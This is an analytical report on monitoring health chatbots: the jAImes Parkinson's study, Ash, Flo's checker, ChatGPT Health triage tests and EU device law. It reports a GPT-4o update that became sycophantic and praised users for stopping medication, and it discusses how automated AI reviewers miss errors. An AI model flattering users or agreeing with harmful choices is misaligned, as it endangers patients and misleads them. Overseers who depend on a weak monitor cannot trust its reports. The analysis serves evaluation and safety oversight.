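If Doctronic's chatbot reaches its third phase, doctors will read only 5–10% of its renewals. A team in Germany had a language model rate every conversation from the first 129 days of jAImes, a chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. Neurologists then checked a sample of the conversations the model had rated good. This gave the team an estimate of how much its automated monitoring misses, which few operators have.

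### A free service with a checked library

The Parkinson Stiftung, a non-profit foundation in Berlin, offers the chatbot jAImes for free on its website, without registration. Patients, relatives and health professionals can ask it about symptoms, medicines and daily life. The foundation does not intend it for diagnosis, dosing, treatment changes or emergencies. According to an external legal assessment, the EU's rules for medical devices and high-risk AI do not apply to jAImes because its purpose is general.

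Most answers involve two language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 talks to the user and applies the safety rules. For medical questions, it searches a library of 221 documents, including research papers, expert lectures and patient leaflets. Mistral Small 3.2 is instructed to draft an answer using only the retrieved passages, and Claude rewrites the draft in plain language. If a user mentions suicide or a sudden deterioration, the chatbot is supposed to stop advising, respond supportively and direct the person to emergency services.

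Clinicians and a group of users tried the chatbot informally for about six months before its launch on 10 November 2025, but nobody ran a formal validation study. The developer revised the instructions after the first day, then left them, the models and the library unchanged until 20 March 2026, so the results describe a single version. In that period jAImes had 2,035 conversations, about 16 a day. Most were short, and 42% were just one question and one answer.

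### The four parts of CARE-LLM

In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) call their monitoring method CARE-LLM, short for Conversation-level AI Real-world Evaluation.

Monitoring begins with automated triage, in which a model sorts conversations by how much they need human attention. The team used Mistral Medium, which jAImes itself does not use. It rated 1,803 conversations good (88.6%), 224 partly adequate (11.0%) and 8 inadequate (0.4%). Most of the partly adequate ones reflected gaps in the library, such as missing details of local self-help groups or newer drugs, rather than wrong or unsafe answers.

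The model also flagged 212 conversations for human review. The team added those in which users had left negative feedback, for a total of 224. (The number rated partly adequate was also 224, but the two groups are not the same.) Florian Lange, a joint first author, read all 224 and passed 45 to two neurologists, each with more than ten years' experience of movement disorders. The neurologists confirmed five critical events.

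Next, the same two neurologists read 100 conversations drawn at random from the 1,803 rated good. They found critical errors in four. Finally, the team sorted the confirmed failures by type and matched each type to a fix:

| Type of failure | Among flagged conversations | Among 100 rated good | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary: a confident answer that goes beyond the library | 1 | 4 | Add documents, set stricter retrieval thresholds, state uncertainty |
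| Robustness: manipulative wording disrupts the chatbot | 1 | 0 | Revise safety instructions, test with hostile prompts |
| Escalation: the chatbot does not follow its crisis protocol | 3 | 0 | Audit the protocol, test it in realistic use |

### Errors in conversations rated good

All four errors in the sample concerned medicines. The chatbot inappropriately recommended memantine for dementia in Parkinson's disease and suggested amantadine, which is not a first-choice drug for tremor, to treat that symptom. It misstated how long a slow-release form of levodopa, the main Parkinson's drug, keeps working. In the fourth conversation, it misidentified a levodopa product as selegiline, a different medicine.

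The rate of four in 100 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. If it held across all 1,803 conversations rated good, about 72 would contain critical errors, with a range of roughly 29 to 177. Even the lowest of these figures is nearly six times the five events the team found through flags and complaints.

The estimate is only indicative. It depends on four cases, and if the neurologists had judged two of them differently, it would have fallen to 36. Each neurologist read a separate half of the sample, and they discussed only the borderline cases, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed. The interval also assumes that the conversations are independent, although one anonymous user may have had several. Narrowing it to about 3–5% would have required the neurologists to read about 800 of the 1,803 conversations. "Critical" describes only the answer, because the team couldn't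 find out whether anybody acted on it. Lange and colleagues caution against combining the two counts into an overall rate.

Only one of the 224 flagged conversations had a confirmed critical error of the knowledge-boundary type, though about nine would be expected at the rate found among conversations rated good. The numbers are small, but two explanations are plausible. The model may have flagged many conversations in which the chatbot admitted that it had no information, an answer that is incomplete but seldom dangerous. Or the human review may have missed some errors, since Lange set aside 179 conversations that the neurologists never saw. Having the neurologists read a random sample of those 179 would help show whether errors were missed.

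The model rated 232 conversations as less than good, but the team reviewed only 224 in the second step, so at least eight of the 232 had no human review. The random sample did not cover them because it came only from the good group.

None of the other figures an operator might watch would have revealed the drug errors. The share of conversations rated good stayed between 86% and 90% every month, while the errors in the sample occurred at various times from November to February. Users' ratings were also mostly positive (299 of 337). One user complained in a conversation where the chatbot gave wrong details of a clinical trial, but most people who ask what a drug does don't know enough to notice a wrong answer.

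### A suicidal user whom nobody could reach

In three of the flagged conversations, users explicitly expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot gave two of them emergency contacts, though the neurologists judged that its response fell short of the protocol. The third user had recently received a Parkinson's diagnosis, and the chatbot offered no crisis contacts or direct support.

Health chatbots other than jAImes also fail in this way. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health chatbots that talk to patients, found that the most common safety failure was recognising suicidal thoughts but not giving the crisis line. This was also the main remaining failure in the strongest systems.

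Nobody could help the third user afterwards. No clinician was watching conversations as they happened, and the team ran the automated ratings only after the 129 days were over, so a message sent in November would have waited about four months for a human reader. jAImes also does not ask for names or contact details, so the team could not have contacted the user even if someone had read the message within minutes.

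The delay would have been the easiest of these to avoid. The developer revised the crisis protocol on 21–22 March, directly after the analysis exposed the failure, so the automated run must have found the case within a day or two. A nightly run from the start could have found it just as quickly, and any later user in crisis would have had a better protocol. One clinician could have read the flagged conversations each morning, since the model flagged fewer than two a day.

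A nightly run would still have come too late for the person who wrote the message. Help has to arrive during the conversation, and it can be given without knowing the person's name. A separate program could scan each message and display crisis contacts whenever it detects a risk, regardless of the chatbot's reply. jAImes relied on instructions to the model conducting the conversation, so when the model failed to follow them, there was no other safeguard.

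Human supervision is possible but expensive. Brodeur and colleagues needed seven doctors to watch AMIE's 100 scheduled chats live and speak to each patient afterwards to correct any errors. A free service open all night could hardly afford this, but it could offer a direct link to a crisis line that already has staff.

Testing the chatbot before release with a few hundred staged messages that expressed suicidal thoughts in different ways might have prevented the failure. Lange and colleagues concede that more systematic testing might have revealed some of the failures, and they don't present monitoring as a substitute for testing. After the revision, they repeated the conversation that had gone wrong, and this time the chatbot followed the protocol. The developer has therefore fixed one case, but someone who words the same thought differently may still get no help.

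### Anonymity or follow-up

After discovering the missed crisis, the team reconsidered user anonymity but kept it. Lange and colleagues argue that people disclose stigmatised concerns more readily when nobody knows who they are. They also cite the principle in European data protection law that a service should collect no more personal data than it needs.

There is good evidence for the first argument, though much of it comes from soldiers. Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops* describes a study in which American soldiers returning from deployment were two to four times as likely to report mental health problems in an anonymous survey as in the army's official screening. The soldiers feared for their careers, whereas someone asking a foundation's website about Parkinson's disease has less at stake. The effect may well be smaller there, but shame and fear of worrying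 family can also keep people silent.

If jAImes had required a name, the third user might never have mentioned suicide, and there would have been nothing to follow up. An anonymous service that gives crisis contacts every time may well help more people than an identified one that fewer people confide in. But if the service encourages people to confide and then doesn't respond, the main benefit of anonymity is lost. The team's decision is therefore reasonable for an information service, provided that the crisis response works reliably. When the team made the decision, it had just learned that the crisis response was unreliable.

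The team could also link a user's conversations while keeping the user anonymous. *The Airman's Edge Project*, a suicide prevention study in the US military, had participants create a code from their answers to personal questions. The code linked each person's responses over time without revealing who they were, and earlier research had matched up to 92.7% of responses in this way. With such codes, jAImes could recognise a returning user and ask how they were. The team could also tell whether several conversations came from one person, which would improve its statistics. A code does not let anyone telephone a person in danger, but the chatbot could invite users in crisis to leave a number, if somebody were on duty to call it, and everyone else could stay anonymous.

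### Who checked the chatbot

The people who built and run jAImes also led the study. Ssaman Mardi, the other joint first author, owns the company that the foundation paid to develop it. Another author, Jens Volkmann, is the foundation's president. To protect the findings, the team let only the two neurologists decide which events were critical. Neither neurologist has a commercial, financial or governance tie to the company or the foundation. Mardi and Volkmann did not judge individual conversations.

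This is better protection than in Utah, where the doctors who reviewed Doctronic's renewals worked for Doctronic, but it has gaps. Mardi wrote the criteria that the automated model used to rate his own product. The neurologists belong to the same university department as Volkmann, and apart from the random sample, they saw only what Lange, who designed CARE-LLM, passed on to them. An outside group could have drawn its own sample. To its credit, the team looked for errors where its own system had reported none and published what it found.

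The foundation's publicity was less careful. Parkinson Stiftung's *Chancen durch Digitalisierung und KI* (2026), a press release of 25 March, promised reliable answers drawn directly from verified content. In it, Volkmann praised the chatbot's anonymous, round-the-clock support. The release did not mention that the developer had revised the crisis protocol only days before. It also treated a checked library as a guarantee of correct answers. The neurologists' sample showed that this was wrong, though they may not have finished reading it when the release came out.

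### What other automated reviewers catch

Automated review did much better in an audit of Ash, a therapy chatbot made by the New York company Slingshot AI. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them for research, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model screened each one four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash also has a live detector, separate from the chatbot, that displays a banner with crisis contacts. Clinicians read the conversations that the language model had flagged but the detector had missed.

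They confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of these. Ash itself had given crisis contacts in 77, which shows the value of a second safeguard. In the other three, all about self-harm, the user received no crisis contacts during that conversation.

In the first version of the study, which Stamatis and colleagues released in January 2026, clinicians read only flagged conversations, so the failure rate was a lower bound. For the revised version, clinicians who could not see the automated results read a random sample of 600 conversations, a check that CARE-LLM also relies on. They found six conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis contacts in each.

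With only six cases, the 95% interval for the share that the model catches runs from 54% to 100%, so it could be missing nearly half. Stamatis and colleagues also report that crisis contacts were missing in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved a crisis, so Ash could still be failing to provide contacts in half of those.

Even so, Ash's reviewer had an easier task than jAImes's, because it had to recognise a subject that users usually raise in their own words. Catching the memantine error requires knowing which drugs suit which kind of dementia, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one.

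Research on other automated reviewers supports this explanation. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether three models could spot medical answers that left out something important. It measured this by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a complete one. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.66, where random guessing would score 0.5. To find 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers, so the models saved them no work. The best of the three was GPT-5 Mini, and newer models may do better.

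Giving the reviewer the relevant facts seems to help. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) created 416 faulty cases by inserting clinical errors into records of AI agents working with patient files. The six models that reviewed the cases were more reliable when they could see the clinical evidence. Combining the models with a rule-based checker that had access to the full patient record caught 97% of the errors. MedGemma was the only model to miss potentially dangerous overdoses, despite its medical training. For jAImes, the equivalent would be to give the reviewer a trusted drug reference and have it check every claim about a medicine.

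An operator could also choose a stricter reviewer and accept more false alarms, but a large service may produce more than clinicians can read. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians began in September by reading every conversation that Ash's reviewer had flagged in at least one of its four readings and the live detector had missed. By December the company required three flags out of four, because clinicians could not keep up with the false alarms. A small service can handle more of them. The main reviewing model in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) labelled 44% of a set of clinical answers unsafe, while most human reviewers agreed on only 6.7%. In a separate set, it caught all six answers that most clinicians considered unsafe. If a reviewer flagged 44% of jAImes's conversations, clinicians would have about seven a day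 to read.

An AI model that checks a chatbot's answers can do well in tests and still miss problems in use. Flo Health, which makes a women's health app, built a chatbot for questions about sexual well-being and a second model, the Critic, to check its answers. *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women* (McGee, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Critic found 95.8% of the problems in invented cases. The company then released the chatbot to about 3% of eligible users, and clinicians read responses every day until they had covered 5,000. They found inaccurate and potentially unsafe answers that the Critic had missed, and concluded that they could not rely on it to choose which responses they should read.

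Flo's procedure avoided two of the weaknesses of the jAImes launch, because clinicians tested the chatbot formally before release and read real conversations each day. But everyone who wrote the study was employed by Flo or consulted for it, and the study had too little data to confirm that the chatbot met the company's safety target, which was for fewer than 0.02% of responses to risk major harm. Clinicians found no such responses among 5,195, but by the rule of three the true rate could be almost 0.06%. Confirming the target would have taken about 15,000 responses.

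For routine use, McGee and colleagues planned to have clinicians read a random 5% of conversations, up to 50 a week, along with any that the Critic or users flagged. During the trial, two of the 5,195 responses could have caused significant harm. At that rate, clinicians would find one such response a year in the random sample. Flo never reached wider release, so this plan remains untested.

Operators also have to keep checking the reviewer, because its miss rate can change whenever they update the chatbot or the reviewing model. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends running the reviewer regularly on a fixed set of cases with known answers and raising an alert if its performance shifts by more than 5%. This would catch a change in the reviewer, but clinicians need to check a fresh random sample to find new kinds of error by the chatbot.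 jAImes already needs such a check, because the 4% was measured before the developer replaced the model that drafts answers from the library, at the first maintenance after the study.

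## ChatGPT Health and consumer chatbots outside device approval

jAImes had about 16 conversations a day. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, by its maker's count, and no regulator has authorised it for that purpose. OpenAI decides what to test, what to monitor and when to withdraw a version, and most of what outsiders know about the results comes from its own announcements.

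### A health service inside a general chatbot

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT. Users could connect their medical records and wellness apps, then ask about a test result, a diet or an insurance plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT health questions. At launch, OpenAI admitted only a small group from a waiting list to the new space.

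OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that those early users had more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space. When the company began opening the service to all US adults on 23 July, it therefore let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. Free users had GPT-5.5 Instant by then, and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol.

The release resembles staged certification, except that nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the wider launch. The company cited extensive testing by physicians and better benchmark scores but published no pass mark.

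### Why the FDA has not reviewed it

OpenAI states that Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that it supports medical care without replacing it. The FDA starts from a product's intended use when deciding whether it is a medical device, so this statement is OpenAI's main reason for not treating Health as one.

The FDA had relaxed its policy the day before the launch. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency would limit regulation of wearables and software that support healthy lifestyles, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health To Connect Medical Records, Wellness Apps*. Makary has also said that ChatGPT should be promoted, while warning about major safety concerns.

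The agency issued two revised guidance documents that day. Under the one on general wellness, it does not regulate low-risk products that help people with things like sleep, fitness and diet. The one on decision-support software interprets a 2016 law that removed some of this software from the definition of a device. That exemption covers only software that advises health professionals and lets them check the basis for its recommendations themselves.

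ChatGPT's tips on sleeping better fit the wellness policy. Its advice on whether an asthma attack needs an emergency department fits neither document, because it concerns a disease and goes to a patient. OpenAI's statement of purpose keeps that advice outside device review only as long as the FDA accepts the statement. But OpenAI says its work with physicians has shaped how urgently the chatbot encourages people to see a clinician, so the FDA could argue from the product's design that triage is part of its intended use, though it does not appear to have done so.

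Many people ask chatbots about their own symptoms. *CARE-Bench* cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which involved assessing personal symptoms or discussing a condition. If ChatGPT's users behave similarly, tens of millions of them do this every week.

### The first independent test

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a test of ChatGPT Health by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. They tested the product in the first weeks after launch, before OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March.

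Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that the team wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies. Three doctors decided how urgently each patient needed care, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers then presented each scenario in 16 versions, producing 960 responses. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance.

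ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. It sent patients with a stroke or a severe allergic reaction to hospital, but often failed to send those with worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In one asthma case, it advised waiting even though its own explanation included early signs of respiratory failure. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health also told 64% of patients who only needed rest at home to do something more, such as book an appointment, though it sent none of the non-emergency cases to an emergency department.

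ChatGPT Health handled suicidal crises worse. It was designed to show a banner with a crisis line number, but did so in only four of 14 scenarios with suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared more reliably for people at lower risk than for those who described a specific plan to harm themselves, which a clinician would treat as a sign of greater danger.

Some 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT questions about health of any kind. The hospital's announcement gave the impression that this many were using ChatGPT Health, which still had a waiting list.

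### How far the result depends on the format of the test

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also argued that the tool is built for conversations of several turns and that it was still improving the product, which had few users, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated part of this response, and thought a chatbot that misses emergencies described in clean clinical language was unlikely to do better with patients' incomplete accounts.

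In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how the test produced its headline figure. The prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), using only the information in the message and asking no questions.

D was the only acceptable answer for just four of the 60 scenarios, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis. Each scenario had 16 versions, giving 64 responses, of which 33 (51.6%) were too low. That percentage excludes the strokes and allergic reactions that the chatbot handled well. The errors occurred in 28 of the 32 asthma responses but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses, so the average describes neither condition well. Sixteen versions of one patient are also weak evidence of how the chatbot would handle other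 emergencies.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the original 60 scenarios, in one version each, to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had the scenarios rewritten as a patient might put them, without adding or removing facts, and let the models answer some versions in prose. On the four emergencies, the models' answers were too low this often:

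| Wording of the scenario | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | 21% | 50% |

Much of the 50% comes from the scoring, although it appears to confirm the Mount Sinai result. For ketoacidosis without laboratory values, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The scale has no level between D and C, and C means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The two language models used as judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, and they often scored this advice as C. No answer to the rewritten emergencies scored lower than C.

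Format can also push the results the other way. In an earlier experiment with the team's own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in all 25 prose answers and in none of the letter answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation improves triage, but withdrew that general claim when the larger experiment contradicted it.

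The work of Fraile Navarro and colleagues is a good reason not to quote 51.6% as the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT misses. It is weaker evidence that the product is safe, because they tested the underlying models instead of ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and stopped each test after the first answer. About 60% of the prose answers made the decision to seek emergency care depend on something the patient still had to check or report. That is sensible if the patient follows through, but participants in the Oxford trial often left out important details. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want a test in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers. A trial with real users would also show whether people act on conditional advice.

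The asthma case remains in dispute. Given symptoms but no measurements, the six models mostly rated it less urgent than the answer key did in every format, and ChatGPT Health did so in 15 of 16 versions. Either the models make the same mistake or the answer key is too strict. The doctor who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues doubted that a patient who could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler had to go to the emergency department, but the Mount Sinai doctors thought the patient did. A regulator would have to settle this disagreement before using the case as a pass-fail test.

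None of this affects the finding about suicide, because the crisis banner is a feature of the product and does not appear when researchers query the models directly.

### Later models

Two other tests suggest how newer models perform, although neither repeats the Mount Sinai study. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. If the cases were independent, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be from about 3% to 19%. This result is encouraging compared with the earlier asthma results, but the cases were different and the graders accepted some alternative answers.

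*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 errors in which a chatbot underrated a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23, and in 95.6% of all answers that had a confidence rating. If an operator had asked clinicians to review only the answers given with lower confidence, they would have missed all 23 errors.

### What OpenAI measures

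OpenAI's main test is HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with scoring rules written by physicians. The scoring criteria include accuracy, safety and whether the model tells people to see a clinician when it should. More than 260 physicians in 60 countries have advised the company, and by June 2026 they had reviewed over 700,000 example responses.

In a separate comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to answer health questions in writing, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these answers with the models' answers. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' and found that they less often missed warning signs or a needed referral, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). This is a more demanding test than an exam, but it measures the quality of the answers rather than how well people do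 with them, which the Oxford trial measured.

OpenAI also monitors real use with automated programs that flag possible factual errors in health answers. The company reports that the share of answers with at least one flag fell by 71% in two months. Unlike the Parkinson's team, it has not published how many errors its monitors miss. If a new model's errors are harder to spot, the number of flags will fall even if the number of errors does not. OpenAI also gave no starting rate. If it was 1%, a 71% fall would leave nearly 3 million flagged answers in every billion, and ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week. A check for factual errors may also miss advice that is factually correct but not urgent enough.

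OpenAI was more open about suicide. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of people using ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. An updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version.

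That 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. But if the chatbot failed only 1% of those 1.2 million people, 12,000 people a week would receive an inadequate reply. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the real figure is higher or lower. Three months after OpenAI published these results, the Mount Sinai team found the faulty banner in a new product whose makers presumably knew about them.

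### A fault that users found first

By 25 April 2025 OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to all users. They soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with almost anything. Some posted exchanges in which it praised people for stopping their medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI later published an account of what had gone wrong. The new version had done well in automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative.

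Post-market monitoring worked quickly here because the fault was common and easy to see in a screenshot, and because OpenAI controlled the model and still had the old version. An update that made ChatGPT slightly worse at recognising ketoacidosis would cause no such outcry, because the advice would sound calm and plausible and few patients would connect it with what happened to them later.

### What outside supervision would add

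In Utah, Doctronic has to send the state monthly reports, and the state can end the pilot at any time. OpenAI has no comparable arrangement for health advice in the United States. It can publish a favourable trend without the figures behind it, and independent researchers have to test the product from the outside, as the Mount Sinai team did.

Privacy is an obstacle to sharing conversations, but Slingshot AI's study of Ash used conversations from people who had agreed to take part in research. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly health users agreed, researchers would have conversations from 300,000 people a week. These volunteers might differ from other users, but independent clinicians could still read a random sample of their conversations and estimate how many errors OpenAI's monitors miss.

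OpenAI also has no duty to report injuries to the FDA while the agency does not treat ChatGPT as a device. Such a duty would do little by itself if OpenAI never learned of the injuries. OpenAI could detect some of them through users' connected health records, which few chatbot operators have. These records can include recent visits and laboratory results, so OpenAI could check whether people whom ChatGPT had told to stay at home later went to hospital. It has promised not to use the records to train its foundation models or target advertising. It would need to ask users separately for permission to look for harm in them, and some would probably agree.

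Only OpenAI can readily suspend the service or part of it, and the company would bear the cost. An outside authority could help without closing ChatGPT, for example by requiring OpenAI to answer every conversation about a particular emergency with a fixed message written by clinicians until a new version passes a test.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, has proposed some limits. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends that fewer than 0.01% of a health chatbot's conversations be flagged as unsafe, both before and after release. If 300 million people each had one conversation a week, that limit would allow nearly 30,000 unsafe conversations weekly. It also counts only flagged conversations, so an operator with a poor detector could meet it easily. CHAI's limits are recommendations, and no company loses permission to operate by exceeding them.

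### State laws, inquiries and lawsuits

Several US states have passed laws on chatbots and mental health, but none of those described here establishes supervision of medical advice. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, so whether ChatGPT qualifies is open to dispute.

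The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. If one chatbot refers 900 of its 1,000 users in crisis and another refers 1,000 of its 2,000, the second has more referrals even though it missed half of its users in crisis. California would learn more if it also required operators to have clinicians read a random sample of conversations and report how many crises the chatbot missed.

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, though licensed therapists may still use AI for administration and some supporting tasks. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI systems can provide mental health care. These laws mainly affect products marketed as therapy. Slingshot blocked its chatbot Ash in Illinois and complained that the state had not restricted general chatbots. The complaint has some merit, since Ash had a separate crisis detector and a published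 audit of its failures, while people in Illinois can still discuss their depression with ChatGPT.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive claims whether or not a product is a medical device. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children and teenagers. The order gave the FTC access to internal information for one inquiry, but not routine access. Deception law is also poorly suited to medical errors, because a company that tells users not to rely on its chatbot for diagnosis has made few medical promises that it could break.

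Three lawsuits allege that ChatGPT's health advice harmed users. One, over a Florida man who nearly died, accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). Another alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). In October 2026, Dupré reported in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that a family was suing over the death of a woman who had allegedly stopped her epilepsy medication with the chatbot's encouragement.

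These are allegations, and the courts must decide what caused each injury. The licensing argument is interesting because Utah had to promise Doctronic that it would not treat the company's renewals as unlicensed practice. OpenAI has no such promise from Utah and relies on its claim that it does not practise medicine. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose internal records and pay for harm, but only after somebody has been hurt and found a lawyer. OpenAI's terms limit its liability to $100, according to The Medical Republic's *Who’s accountable when your AI health assistant gets it wrong?*, although courts do not always enforce such limits.

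### Certification based on what a chatbot can do

Device regulation and the therapy bans depend heavily on how a company describes its product. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, propose basing certification on what a system demonstrably does. A consumer chatbot that gives people substantial help with triage, for example, would need a certificate even if its maker called it a wellness tool.

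The requirements would become stricter as the risk increases. Liu and Liu would judge risk by how severe and urgent the medical problems are, whether the harm is reversible, how directly users can act on the advice, and how many people use the system. Every certified chatbot would need safeguards for crises, language that people with limited health literacy can follow, and checks for unequal treatment of different groups. After release, companies would have to report adverse events, publish information about performance, and accept independent safety evaluations.

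ChatGPT would probably belong in the strictest category. It advises on emergencies, where delay can be fatal, and people can follow its advice without consulting anyone. A bad update would also reach hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI could no longer avoid review by stating that the service is not for diagnosis. It would have to show how well ChatGPT performs the tasks people use it for.

The difficulty is deciding which systems should need certification. Almost any capable language model can discuss symptoms, so a rule based on capability could require a medical certificate for a coding assistant or a model that someone runs on a laptop. Companies might respond by making their chatbots refuse health questions, which would hurt people who have nobody else to ask. A threshold based on use would be narrower. For instance, a regulator could require certification only for chatbots that handle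 more than a million conversations about symptoms a month. Somebody would have to count these conversations, but OpenAI already classifies its traffic well enough to report how many people ask about health.

Certification would also have to keep up with new versions of the product. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, and both went to free users. If certification took six months, a version would be out of date before it was certified. Srivastava's register of evidence would save little retesting, because nearly every claim about ChatGPT depends on the model. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their framework is partly anticipatory and that nobody has tried some of its designs in practice.

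Governments may have some influence even without a new licensing system, because AI companies want access to medical records. Bettina McMahon, who runs the government-funded health information service Healthdirect Australia, suggests in *The Medical Republic* that health assistants be allowed to read patients' public records if they meet safety standards. The government could withdraw access at any point. This conditional authorisation would have a sanction that is easy to use, since people would keep the chatbot and lose only the connection to their records. But the threat would matter only to companies that wanted the records, and a chatbot can give dangerous advice about asthma without them.

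## Continuing duties under European and British law

European law already requires much of what Liu and Liu want if a chatbot counts as a medical device. It requires approval before release and sets duties that last as long as the product is in use. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, covers medical devices of every kind, including software. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, though most of these duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

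### What the Medical Device Regulation requires

As in the United States, whether software is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. Software intended for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease qualifies. Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if such a decision could seriously harm someone's health, and Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is Class I, for which makers generally declare compliance themselves.

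Software above Class I needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that national authorities have designated to assess products. The maker chooses the notified body and pays it. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the notified body reassesses the product before renewing the certificate. The notified body also audits the maker at least once a year, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements.

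Every manufacturer needs a post-market surveillance plan. It must also write a safety report every year for a Class IIb or III device, and at least every two years for a Class IIa device. The report includes an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. The FDA's adverse event database lacks that figure. In Europe the notified body can see the estimate, but the public usually can't.

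Makers have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died. An event that could have killed a patient counts even if a clinician stepped in. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance on the AI Act that the MDR's definition of an incident also includes "deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device". Drift can therefore count as an incident too.

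Makers must report any statistically significant increase in minor incidents. Their surveillance plan must state the method they will use to detect an increase and the period they will observe. This is close to the sequential testing that suits a chatbot, but makers can only count incidents that somebody notices.

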